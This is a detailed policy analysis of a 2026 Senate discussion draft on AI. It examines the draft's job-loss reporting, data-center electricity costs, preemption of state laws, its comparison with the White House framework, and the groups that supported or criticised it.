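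- employees laid off, or contractors dropped, because AI replaced or automated their work
- employees and contractors hired because of AI
- vacated positions left unfilled because of AI
- employees and contractors retrained because of AI

In each case the employer would have to count changes due to AI "in whole or in part." The department would have 180 days to write rules extending the requirement to some large private companies.

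The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish a summary of the reports every quarter, along with the underlying data. The draft provides for procedures to protect the confidential information of private companies, but not of public ones. Unions and investors might therefore be able to look up how many people a particular public company had replaced with AI.

An employer that failed to report properly could owe the Treasury up to $1 million per violation. The draft applies the same penalty to federal agencies, which would be paying the Treasury with federal money. The Labor Department "or any other person" could sue. Winning plaintiffs would recover their legal fees but not the penalty, so lawyers might have more reason to sue than laid-off workers would. Federal courts would probably dismiss suits by people with no personal stake, since the Constitution requires plaintiffs there to show a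 concrete injury, but some state courts are less strict.

### Why "in whole or in part" is hard to measure

Suppose a retailer employs 300 people to answer customers' calls. Its sales fall, cutting the number of calls by 10%, and it introduces a chatbot that handles 20% of the remaining calls. It now needs 216 people and lays off 84.

Without the chatbot, the retailer would have laid off 30 people instead of 84, so AI seems to account for 54 of the layoffs. But if sales had not fallen, the chatbot would still have eliminated 60 jobs. The company could also report all 84, because AI contributed to the layoffs and nobody can say which employees lost their jobs to the chatbot and which to weak sales. All three figures are defensible, and Title II does not specify which to report. If companies used different methods, the national total would combine counts of different things.

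Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people employers lay off or discharge in a typical month.

The true number could be higher or lower. Executives may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than falling sales, or avoid mentioning it because they fear bad publicity. Companies also seem more willing to cite AI in an announcement than on a government form. New York added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, and no employer answered yes in the first several months.

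A count of layoffs also misses jobs that companies never fill. Title II would capture some of these, because an employer that let 40 people retire and gave their work to AI would have to report it. But the rule covers only positions that someone held during the quarter, so a company that used AI instead of creating 40 new jobs would not have to report those jobs.

Indirect effects are just as difficult. If a translation agency loses its clients to free chatbots and closes, its staff lose their jobs because of AI, even though the agency automated nothing. A company that cuts its marketing staff to pay for data centers has also laid people off because of AI, but without replacing them with it. Title II's broad definition of a job effect might cover both cases, but its specific rule on layoffs would not.

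The count of hires could instead be too high, since a company that wants to look like a good employer could list every new engineer who works with AI. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than its entire count of AI layoffs. A net total would be of limited use, since a laid-off graphic designer cannot easily become an electrician.

Even if companies count differently, the reports could still show trends as long as each company uses the same method every quarter, and the industry codes would show where changes were happening. The Labor Department could make the figures much better by requiring one method, such as estimating how many people the company would have employed without AI. Title II lets the department ask for additional information, but Congress should settle the main definition before attaching million-dollar penalties to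 it.

### Title XI: who pays for data centers' electricity

When a utility builds power plants and lines for a new data center, it normally recovers the cost through the rates its customers pay. If the data center does not cover its share, households and other businesses pay more. To prevent this, Title XI would have the Secretary of Energy sign agreements with companies that own or run data centers, or plan to within five years. It covers data centers that need at least 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes.

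A company would commit to supply or buy new power for its data centers, pay for the grid upgrades they require and negotiate separate rates with utilities and states. It would also have to hire and train local workers and, where possible, share its backup power in emergencies.

Blackburn took these commitments almost word for word from the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the pledge on 4 March, two weeks before she released her draft, according to the EPA (2026). In July Trump extended it to governors, state legislators, developers and power providers.

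Under the pledge, companies pay for the power and infrastructure built for them "whether they use the electricity or not," but the draft leaves out the quoted phrase. Title XI requires companies to pay the new rates, but those rates might not cover unused capacity. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on equipment for a data center and plans to recover $30 million a year, ignoring interest. If the data center uses only half the expected power and pays only for what it uses, the utility is short $15 million a year. Spread over 300,000 households, that would add $50 to each annual bill. Adding the pledge's phrase to the draft would fix this.

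Enforcement is also weak. A company that refused to sign an agreement would lose federal incentives only if the Secretary decided that the agreement was necessary to protect ratepayers. The Secretary would also choose which loans, grants, tax breaks or other benefits to withhold. This could seriously threaten a company that relied on federal land or loans, but not one that received little federal help.

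Title XI would pressure companies to sign agreements but has no specific penalty for breaking them, so it would do less to make companies keep their promises. Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* argues for enforcing the voluntary pledge.

### The September data center bill

In September 2026, Congress considered a different solution, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Republican Gabe Evans of Colorado and Democrat Kathy Castor of Florida led in the House. The bill would require state regulators, who approve most utility rates, to consider a standard under which large customers pay the full additional cost of their service, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*. Regulators would have to start considering it within a year and finish within two,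 but could reject the standard.

Senate Democrats wanted binding rules. The Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate as lawmakers take final votes* (2026) described an alternative by Martin Heinrich of New Mexico that would direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write them.

| | Title XI | Ratepayer Protection Act | Heinrich's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Energy Secretary, through agreements with companies | State utility regulators | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission |
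| Customers covered | Data centers of 20 megawatts or more | Large customers of 100 megawatts or more | Large electricity customers |
| Must they pay for grid upgrades? | Yes, if they sign | Only if the state adopts the standard | Yes |
| Consequence of refusing | Possible loss of federal incentives | None for a state that declines | Not optional |

The 100-megawatt threshold, which appears in a summary from Congressman Gabe Evans's office, would leave out many data centers that Title XI covers. But a state rule would directly control what the utility charges, which is a major advantage over an agreement with the Energy Department. Title XI can make a company negotiate new rates, but a state regulator could still reject them.

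After the House passed the bill, Republicans tried to pass it in the Senate without a recorded vote. A Democrat objected and proposed an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy*. On 30 September the motion to take up the bill fell three votes short of the 60 it needed. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reported that Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock were the only Democrats in favor.

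Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless." John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of denying his party a victory before the midterm elections. Both explanations are plausible, because the bill required very little and its Senate champion, Jon Husted of Ohio, was in a close race in which his opponent's advertisements called him the "face of data centers."

The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill again by early December. More states were already adopting special rates for large customers, and analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" that change, according to Howland (2026) in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*.

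## The White House framework and the promise of one rulebook

On 20 March 2026, two days after Blackburn released her draft, the Trump administration sent Congress its own recommendations for a national AI law, which Trump had asked for in his December order. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is four pages long and is not legally binding. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted Congress to act on it "this year," according to Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*.

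Blackburn claims that her draft would accomplish the framework's goals and create one federal rulebook for AI. The first claim is about half right, but the draft's text does not support the second.

### What the White House asked for

The administration wants few new federal duties and no new regulator. Existing agencies would oversee AI in the fields they already know, and industry would lead the work on standards.

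Children are the main exception. If minors are likely to use an AI service, the White House wants Congress to require that service to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Parents would get tools to control privacy settings, screen time and content. The services would also have to check ages by a commercially reasonable method that protects privacy, such as a parent's statement of the child's age. But the White House also wants Congress to avoid ambiguous content standards and "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive lawsuits.

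The administration repeats its view that training AI on copyrighted works is lawful. It wants the courts to settle the question and asks Congress not to do anything that would affect their decision.

The framework would stop states from penalizing developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." If a swindler used a chatbot to write fake emails from a bank, a state could prosecute the swindler but could not fine the chatbot's developer. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) described the plan as shielding developers from lawsuits, which is a little too broad because the White House did not ask Congress for general immunity.

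The framework's most ambitious proposal is for Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." States could not regulate AI development or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. They would keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and "laws of general applicability," including laws on fraud and consumer protection.

Lawyers disagree about how much state law the framework would displace. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) called the preemption "targeted," while Latham & Watkins called it broad. The list of exceptions supports the first description, but the bar on regulating AI development supports the second because it would apply to the state laws that AI companies have fought hardest.

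The framework's exception for child safety laws is narrower than Trump's order suggested. Trump had told his advisers not to propose preempting lawful state laws on child safety. The framework protects "generally applicable laws protecting children," so a state law written specifically for chatbots might not qualify.

### Six objectives or seven

Senator Marsha Blackburn's office said in *What They Are Saying* (2026) that the draft would address the framework's "six key objectives." The White House announcement that accompanied the framework, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), lists the six objectives and adds that the plan "can succeed only if it is applied uniformly across the United States."

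The framework has seven numbered sections, and the seventh is on preemption. Counting six is therefore defensible, but it leaves out preemption, the objective Blackburn's draft does least to meet.

The draft came out before the framework, so Senator Blackburn could not have based it on the published framework. In March, her office presented the draft as a way to codify Trump's executive order. In April, her office presented the same text as a way to accomplish the framework's goals. She may have known what was coming, since she had been talking to the White House, and Latham & Watkins called the two releases "coordinated." Still, the claim that the draft carries out the framework can only mean that the two documents overlap, which has to be checked subject by subject.

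### How the draft compares with the framework

| Objective | What the White House wants | Titles that respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Parental controls, age checks and safety features, without open-ended liability | I, III, IV, V, VII | Exceeds it on age checks and AI companions, contradicts it on liability |
| Communities | Protection from data center costs, faster federal permits, action against AI scams, security agencies that understand frontier models, help for small businesses | VI, X, XI | Matches it on electricity costs, exceeds it on testing, has no title on permits or scams |
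| Creators | Courts to decide fair use, possible group licensing, possible protection against digital replicas | XII, XIII, XIV, XV | Matches it on replicas, contradicts it on fair use, omits group licensing |
| Free speech | A ban on federal pressure over AI content, and a remedy for people harmed by such pressure | VIII, XVI | Provides neither, and partly contradicts it |
| Innovation | Trial programs with lighter rules, access to federal data, no new rulemaking body | IX, X | Mostly matches it, without the trial programs |
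| Workers | AI training in existing programs, more federal study of AI's effects on jobs | II | Exceeds it on job data, has no title on training |
| National standard | Preemption of burdensome state AI laws, with exceptions | XVII, and clauses in IV, V, VII and XII | Contradicts it by leaving most state AI laws in force |

The draft is closest to the framework on electricity costs, digital replicas and research. Elsewhere, Blackburn often shares the administration's concerns but proposes much stricter requirements. The White House wants security agencies to understand the most powerful models, partly by consulting their developers, while Title VI would make developers hand over whatever the Energy Department requested, including a model's weights. A parent's statement of a child's age would satisfy the age check the White House suggests, but probably not Title V, which requires a method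 that reliably tells adults from minors.

The conflict over liability is harder to resolve. Title I has no list of harms, and Title VII would make developers strictly liable for dangerous defects, even when someone misuses a product in a foreseeable way. Both titles cover children, so Blackburn could not easily avoid the conflict by pointing out that the framework warns about open-ended liability only in its section on children.

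National Law Review's *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) lists Section 230 as another disagreement, along with copyright and developer liability. The framework does not mention Section 230, but repealing it would expose online services to many new lawsuits, which is hard to reconcile with the administration's wish to limit litigation.

On free speech, the White House wants to stop federal officials from pressuring AI companies over content and to let Americans seek redress when officials try. Blackburn's provisions instead target the companies. Title VIII would have them report political bias to a federal agency, and Title XVI would set neutrality rules for models the government buys. Title XVI also expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a company would have to sue under another law if an official used the neutrality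 rules to punish it for its chatbot's opinions.

The administration wants no new rulemaking body, and the draft would have the FTC, the Labor Department and other existing agencies write the rules. But Title VI would have the Secretary of Energy advise Congress on whether permanent oversight might need "a new agency."

Alston & Bird judged that the draft "generally reflects" the framework's priorities. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework as Congress Weighs Competing Legislative* stressed that Blackburn's requirements are "significantly more prescriptive." Both are right, because the draft covers most of the subjects Trump chose, but often not in the way he asked.

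### One rulebook, clause by clause

The Act's full name includes the goal of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos," but the text from Senator Blackburn's office has no general clause displacing state AI laws. Five clauses deal with state law, and four of them mainly preserve it.

**Section 441** applies to Title IV, on children's online safety. It overrides a state law only to the extent that the law conflicts with the title, and it lets states set stronger protections for minors. For example, Title IV would require platforms to limit late-night notifications to minors by default, and a state could ban them.

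Section 505(e), which applies to Title V on chatbots, preserves any state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users. That test is easy to apply if a state copies Title V and raises the fines. It is harder if a state requires chatbots to connect suicidal users to a crisis line but does not require age checks, because that law is stronger than Title V in one way and weaker in another. Even if a court decided that section 505(e) did not protect such a law, the law would probably stand, since a company could obey both it and Title V.

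A state law banning chatbot companies from collecting proof of age would directly conflict with Title V, because no company could follow both. The state would argue that its law protects users' privacy, and a court would have to decide whether section 505(e) covers that kind of protection.

Section 734 applies to Title VII, on product liability, and displaces state law only where the two conflict. The state laws at risk would mostly be those that favor AI companies. If a state capped damages against AI developers at $250,000, the cap would probably not apply to a Title VII suit.

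Section 1202(g), in Title XII, is the only clause that expressly preempts a category of state claims. It would block most new state claims over digital replicas in expressive works but preserve every claim that exists on the day before enactment. States would therefore have a good reason to pass new replica laws while Congress was still debating. They could probably keep regulating fake endorsements after enactment if courts decided that an ordinary advertisement is not an expressive work.

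Section 1701 applies to the whole Act. It keeps the Act from displacing any "generally applicable law" and, despite its heading, "Preemption," doesn't preempt anything. It gives two examples of such law, common law and "sectoral governance." Common law is the law that judges develop through their decisions, including most negligence law. Sectoral governance presumably means the rules for a particular field, such as insurance or medicine.

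Several titles, including those on the duty of care, federal testing and bias audits, have no preemption clause, so courts would apply the ordinary rules of conflict preemption to them. Most state AI laws add duties and do not forbid what the draft would require, so they would usually survive. Trump attacked Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination by name in his order, but Title VIII would not stop a state from having such a law, because a company could audit a hiring system for political bias under federal law and for racial bias under state law.

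Most of the draft's rules would therefore set a minimum that states could exceed. A company would have to follow the new federal rules and almost all the state rules it follows now.

### How far section 1701 reaches

Section 1701 applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act, so it could override the clauses in individual titles. That override would help the parents of Emma, the teenager in the hypothetical chatbot case. Title VII leaves open whether a state's easier test for defective products would survive, but that test usually comes from common law, which section 1701 preserves. Title VII also bars companies from using their terms of service to waive rights under "applicable State law," which suggests Blackburn's staff expected state claims to continue.

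The same words create a problem for Title XII. In many states, judges created the right to control the commercial use of one's identity. If a state's courts recognized a new common-law claim over cloned voices in songs after enactment, Title XII would preempt it as a new replica claim, while section 1701 would preserve it as common law. Courts often let a specific clause prevail over a general one, but "notwithstanding" normally means that the general clause prevails.

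The larger uncertainty is over what counts as "generally applicable." The phrase is supposed to describe a law that does not single out AI, but Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found very little agreement among experts and no court cases that help much in applying it to AI preemption. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* gives the example of a state law that requires employers to check automated hiring tools for racial and gender bias. The underlying ban on discrimination applies to every employer, but the audit requirement applies only to software.

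Blackburn's text is also unclear because it extends to laws that "may address artificial intelligence." On a narrow reading, this covers only general laws that happen to reach AI, such as a fraud statute. On a broader reading, it also covers a chapter on AI in a state's insurance code, as part of a scheme for governing a sector. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) went further, listing "laws addressing artificial intelligence" among those the draft would not preempt, and noted that Trump's order had led people to expect the opposite.

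This dispute over the meaning of "generally applicable" would matter much more under the White House's plan. If Congress displaced burdensome AI laws except generally applicable ones, the meaning of that phrase would decide whether many laws survived. Under Blackburn's draft, a state law outside section 1701 stands unless another part of the Act displaces it.

### Two state laws under the draft

Bullock thinks a court would probably find that Senate Bill 53, California's law on catastrophe protocols, is not generally applicable, because it places new duties specifically on AI companies. Section 1701 would then not protect the law, but the law would probably not need protection, because Title VI covers similar models without a preemption clause and a developer could follow its California protocols while taking part in the federal tests.

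A company's best argument against the California law would be about secrecy, since the federal tests are classified and California makes developers publish information about their risk assessments. But the California law allows redactions to protect national security, so a developer could leave out the classified results. The California law would therefore survive the March draft almost intact. The December outline would have preempted state laws of this kind, as Jones Walker noted, and the White House's bar on state regulation of AI development would also override the California law.

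Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify in theory. It prohibits the unauthorized reproduction of an artist's voice by any technological means, so it does not single out AI, although Tennessee plainly passed it because of AI. Bullock uses it as an example of a law that experts would classify differently. The March draft avoids the question by preserving existing replica claims, including Tennessee's, which date from 2024.

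Blackburn's bill would protect her state's current law better than later additions to it. If Tennessee created a new claim over cloned voices in songs after the bill was enacted, Title XII would preempt it unless a court found the claim generally applicable.

Barnes & Thornburg took a similar view of state laws in general, expecting many of those on transparency, bias audits and algorithmic accountability to survive. The firm warned clients not to assume they could retire their state compliance programs. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office wrote in the summary it published with the draft that the Act does not preempt generally applicable law. At a Washington conference on 17 June, Blackburn said the bill she was preparing would include a limited preemption of state laws, MLex (2026) reported. The March draft's preemption is also limited, so "one federal rulebook" is not a fair description of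 it.

### The case for a single national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that a company usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about training can change the chatbot used by Tennesseans, who have no vote in California. The White House adds that AI development affects foreign policy and national security, which are federal responsibilities. In *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, the think tank R Street Institute welcomed the preemption proposal as important for both the economy and competition with China.

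Cost is the most practical argument for preemption, and it is strongest for small companies. Suppose a firm with ten employees sells a hiring tool in 20 states, and each state requires its own $15,000 bias audit every year. The firm would pay $300,000 a year, while a single national audit might cost $15,000. Google could easily afford the difference, but the small firm might leave the market, so preemption could increase competition.

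The argument for one rulebook is weaker where states have similar requirements. A company can often meet the strictest state's rule and use the same product everywhere, as many do with privacy law. Congress could also reduce duplication without displacing state laws, for example by requiring every state to accept the same audit report. But states sometimes make incompatible demands, and only a federal rule or a court can resolve those conflicts.

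Anyone persuaded by these arguments has little reason to support the March draft as written. The firm with the hiring tool would still need its 20 state audits, and Title VIII would add a federal one.

### The case for leaving states free

States have acted on AI while Congress has mostly argued about it. They can correct their mistakes faster than Congress can, and they can copy what works in other states. A single federal standard would be harder to fix. For example, Title VI's computing threshold may already be out of date, and Congress would have to approve any change. If states could not regulate the same models, they could not cover any that the threshold missed until Congress updated it.

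Just Security's main objection is that the White House framework borrows its key terms from other areas of law. When courts decide whether a state law places an undue burden on interstate commerce, they weigh that burden against the law's local benefits. The framework mentions only the burden. A judge who followed it literally could strike down a useful safety law for slowing AI adoption, without considering how many people the law protected.

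The rule about conduct that is lawful without AI has a similar flaw, because a state might reasonably want rules for software that it would not impose on a person or business doing the same thing. A shop can legally set its own prices, but if competing shops all feed their private data into one pricing program, the program can help them coordinate in ways that antitrust law was not designed to catch. Offering emotional support is also legal, but a chatbot that imitates a therapist can make people dependent on it.

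Just Security also accuses AI companies of telling legislators that existing laws are enough, then telling courts that those laws do not cover chatbots. The accusation has some merit, since AI developers have argued in court that chatbots are services and therefore fall outside product liability law. But a company may sincerely believe that existing law is sufficient and that it has not broken it. The better response is to make clear which laws apply, as Title VII would do by treating AI systems as products.

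The claim that AI development is inherently interstate shows why Congress may regulate it, but does not prove that states should stay out, since they already regulate many products that cross their borders. The national security argument is better because no state has the classified information needed to judge whether a model could help a foreign government build a weapon, and 50 separate attempts to find out would waste the time of scarce experts.

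Just Security complains that the White House would take power from states while adding few federal protections. The omissions it lists include reports on job losses and safety tests before release, both of which are in Blackburn's draft. She could therefore make a better case for preemption than the White House can, but her draft contains very little preemption.

The Center for American Progress (2025) prefers narrow preemption paired with strong federal protections, and cites the Clean Air Act, which lets states adopt stronger protections than the federal baseline. The act's rules for new cars are a compromise. States generally can't set their own emission standards, but California can seek federal permission to do so, and other states can then copy California's standards, so carmakers face at most two sets. Congress could try something similar for the training and testing of large models,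 where 50 different rules would do the most harm, while leaving states free to regulate how schools, employers and hospitals use them.

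## The supporters announced in April 2026

Blackburn announced a list of supporters on 22 April 2026, five weeks after releasing the draft. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists 22 organizations and one individual, the former FBI agent John Iannarelli, along with the words "and more." All 23 supplied statements. Some praised Blackburn more warmly than her bill, and the supporters disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws.

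Ten of the 22 organizations represent songwriters, authors, film studios, publishers or other rights holders. The other twelve are four child-safety and family groups, four conservative groups, and four organizations that work on AI policy, although a few would fit in two categories. Most of the statements do not cite the bill's titles by number, so the last column lists the titles that cover the subjects each statement raises.

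| Type | Organizations | Main concern | Titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Authors Guild, Copyright Alliance, National Music Publishers' Association, American Society for Collective Rights Licensing | AI training on copyrighted works | XIII, XV |
| Creators | Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) | AI training and cloned voices | XII, XV |
| Creators | Broadcast Music Inc. (BMI), Nashville Songwriters Association International | Protection for songwriters | XII, XV |
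| Creators | Motion Picture Association, News/Media Alliance | Intellectual property alongside AI innovation | XII–XV |
| Creators | CreativeFuture | Film and television jobs, and liability for foreseeable harm | I, XV |
| Family | ParentsSOS, Institute for Family Studies | Social media and chatbots that harm children | IV, V |
| Family | Enough Is Enough | Children's safety and the right to sue AI developers | V, VII |
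| Family | Wired Human | Manipulative social media and Section 230 | III, IV |
| Conservative | Concerned Women for America Legislative Action Committee, Digital Progress Institute | Children's safety | IV, V |
| Conservative | Article III Project | Political bias and a single national framework | VIII, XVI |
| Conservative | Alliance for a Better Future | Protections for families, with careful preemption | IV, V, XVII |
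| AI policy | AI Policy Network | Loss of control over AI and its use as a weapon | VI, IX |
| AI policy | Alliance for Secure AI | Testing, accountability and jobs | II, VI, VII |
| AI policy | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Families, workers and public trust in AI | II, IV, V |
| AI policy | Encode AI | National security | VI |

The list overstates the number of independent supporters. The Institute for Family Studies belongs to the Alliance for a Better Future, and several of the creator groups, including the RIAA and the Motion Picture Association, belong to the Copyright Alliance.

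### The less familiar groups and their money

The Alliance for a Better Future was a month old when it endorsed the draft. It began as a group chat in which conservatives organized against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, as Littlejohn recounted in *Fighting for a Better Future*. It launched publicly on 23 March, with the Heritage Foundation and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation among its members. Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur, chairs it. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported that the alliance planned to spend at least eight figures that year on lobbying and advertising, but did not report where the money would come from.

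The Institute for Family Studies is a right-of-center think tank that works mainly on marriage and family life. Its 2023 revenue was about $1.4 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Institute for Family Studies (IFS)*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, has since recommended a $550,000 grant for the think tank's work on "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI," according to the nonprofit's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). The grant equals about 40% of the think tank's 2023 revenue.

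The grant fits a wider effort to bring social conservatives and AI-safety advocates together. In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute invited about 90 people to a meeting at a New Orleans hotel, which was so secret that guests did not know who else was coming. Church leaders and conservative academics met with union representatives and progressive organizers, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026). The meeting produced a short declaration of shared principles, published two weeks before Blackburn's draft. Her list of supporters therefore drew on an alliance that others had already begun building.

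The AI Policy Network lobbies Congress about the danger of losing control of AI that matches or surpasses people. *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, a 2025 fundraising appeal by Starr, describes more than two dozen private events, usually dinners, with members of Congress over the previous year. The group had received $629,000 over 12 months, all from individuals. Its director, Daniel Colson, also runs the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI.

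Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at the leading AI companies, but it reports donations from ordinary employees at all of those companies. Its other funders include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 2025 recommendations of $516,000 for Encode and $1,635,000 for Colson's polling institute. The money in that round came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. That round also included a recommendation of $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that later called Blackburn's draft a disaster, so a shared donor does not explain who supports the bill.

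Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation in late 2023 and is its president. The group takes no money from for-profit companies and names Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving among its donors. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant to the group of $3 million over two years, according to its *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*.

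Carson also co-founded Public First Action, which has a different donor policy and supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group received $20 million from Anthropic. One of Blackburn's most prominent AI-policy allies therefore also leads a group partly funded by a major AI developer, though this does not make Anthropic a supporter of her draft.

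The Alliance for Secure AI, founded in 2025, is a nonprofit that warns the public about advanced AI. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early Tea Party organizer and has run campaigns for Republican members of Congress. In November 2026 the Alliance joined other nonprofits in suing Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and others to freeze the development of new models, a far stronger measure than the testing program in Title VI.

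### What the supporters agreed to

Only the Article III Project, the Authors Guild and the Nashville Songwriters Association International asked Congress to pass, adopt or advance the bill. Wired Human said it supports the Act, and ParentsSOS called it a potential "game changer" for families. Mike Davis, who runs the Article III Project, called the bill "a major MAGA victory." He had also endorsed the December outline.

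Other groups endorsed particular parts. The Copyright Alliance thanked Blackburn for the draft and praised its provisions on AI training. The Digital Progress Institute singled out the two children's bills that became Titles IV and V. The American Society for Collective Rights Licensing, which collects royalties for photographers and illustrators, strongly supported the bill's "clear affirmation" that creators must control how AI systems use their work. Because it licenses many people's work together, the society had a particular interest in the December proposal to let copyright owners license as a group. Blackburn had dropped that proposal by March, but the society did not mention the omission in its statement.

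Several supporters expected the text to change. Steinhauser called its provisions on testing, accountability and jobs "a strong starting point for bipartisan negotiation" and wanted to help strengthen them. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies called the draft "a great start," and the Alliance for a Better Future called it a foundation to build on.

The Motion Picture Association did not mention the Act in its two-sentence statement. It thanked Blackburn for her commitment to intellectual property and responsible AI innovation, and said it looked forward to more work with her. BMI praised her "ongoing efforts to craft an AI policy" without endorsing a bill. Encode came slightly closer to endorsing the Act, crediting it with showing that Congress can grapple with national security questions, but did not name a provision it wanted enacted. The film association had reason to be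 careful, because studios both use AI and worry about it, and its members include the studio owned by Amazon, which develops AI models.

Blackburn's announcement nevertheless says that all of these organizations support the Act, and her column five days later included the Motion Picture Association in the "growing coalition behind the discussion draft." The groups presumably knew how she would use their words. Still, she uses "support" to describe both Davis's demand for passage and a statement that essentially just offers thanks.

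Groups risked little by praising a discussion draft. No vote was imminent, so they could ask for changes later, and their praise kept them on good terms with a senator who would help write the next version.

### Opposite hopes for state law

Davis praised the bill for putting Trump's executive order into action, including its aims to "end the 50-state patchwork" and preempt state overreach. The Alliance for a Better Future praised it for handling preemption "with care and thoughtfulness." Its founders had organized around the slogan "no preemption without protection," meaning that Congress could override state laws only if it passed strong protections of its own.

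The Alliance's praise fits the March draft better than Davis's, because the draft leaves most state AI laws in force. The Alliance's members also had recent reasons to value state laws. The Daily Signal reported that the White House had tried at least twice to block state bills on AI and child safety, in Utah and Florida.

The AI-policy groups had mostly sided with the states too. The Alliance for Secure AI opposed both the 2025 moratorium and Trump's December order. Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, a secondhand reference page, credits Carson's group with helping to organize a letter against a federal ban on state AI regulation. It lists 130 Republican state lawmakers, 129 Democrats and one independent as signers. Carson praised Blackburn's draft as a "rulebook that puts people first," but he did not call for it to be the only set of AI rules.

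These differences did little harm while the bill was only a draft, but they would matter as soon as Blackburn tried to satisfy the White House. If she added broad preemption, she would please Davis but risk losing the AI-policy groups, and the Alliance for a Better Future would have to decide whether the federal protections were worth accepting preemption. In June, two House members released a rival draft that would override many state laws. The Alliance for Secure AI responded that Congress should set minimum standards and let states go further.

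### How a large bill gains supporters and opponents

An omnibus bill combines many proposals, and legislators write such bills because votes can be traded. A senator who wants one title may accept another that she would never have supported on its own. But combining popular proposals can also produce an unpopular bill.

Suppose a bill has three titles. Of the 100 senators, 70 like each title and 30 strongly oppose it, but no senator opposes more than one. Ninety senators then like two titles and oppose one, and the other ten like all three. The bill passes 100 to 0 if senators vote for any package that contains more they like than dislike, but fails 90 to 10 if they vote against any package containing something they strongly oppose.

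Omnibus bills do best when Congress has to pass them anyway, as with government funding, or when members' objections are mild. Blackburn's draft has neither advantage. The government would not shut down if it failed, and it would repeal Section 230 and end fair use for AI training, either of which could lose a senator's vote.

Unlike senators, interest groups can praise the part of the bill they like and ignore the rest. The Nashville songwriters, for example, can support it without taking a position on classified tests of model weights. The list of 22 supporters is therefore weak evidence that all 22 want the whole bill.

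Some supporters might be hurt by titles of the draft that they did not discuss. The News/Media Alliance represents publishers, many of which host readers' comments, and Title III could expose them to lawsuits over those comments. In its statement, the Alliance praised the draft for protecting content creators but did not mention Section 230.

Bundling also turned possible allies into opponents. ITIF, which criticized the draft as a whole, thinks many of the parental controls and transparency rules in the Kids Online Safety Act "would meaningfully protect children online." It wants Congress to keep working on them separately, because combining them with unrelated proposals makes it harder to debate each proposal properly.

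The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the federal AI standards center. The think tank likes the rule that foreign developers must name a US agent to receive lawsuits, and it supports writing the center into law. But it points out that a separate bill would do that "without the extra baggage," and it considers Blackburn's package a "non-starter." It objects mainly to the provisions on copyright and liability and to the testing program, partly because hackers could steal model weights from the Energy Department.

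### "A mood board" and other criticism

Some of the sharpest criticism came on the day of the release. In *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, Omaar (2026) called the text "a mood board for a set of long-standing grievances with Big Tech." She wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF, whose donors have included large technology companies. She argued that Blackburn had collected flawed bills on liability, content and platforms to advance a political agenda, and that combining them only made them worse. She preferred to leave new technology largely free and regulate particular harms, an approach she credits for the growth of the internet.

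Omaar's description of the draft as a mood board suits the Section 230 repeal and the political bias audits, which come out of years of conservative anger at social media companies. It is less fair to the testing program or the shared research computers. The draft also contains worked-out proposals, including Title IV, one version of which the Senate had already passed in 2024. The Institute for Family Studies' *Four ‘C’heers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* similarly defends the draft by arguing that much of it comes from bills with broad support in both parties.

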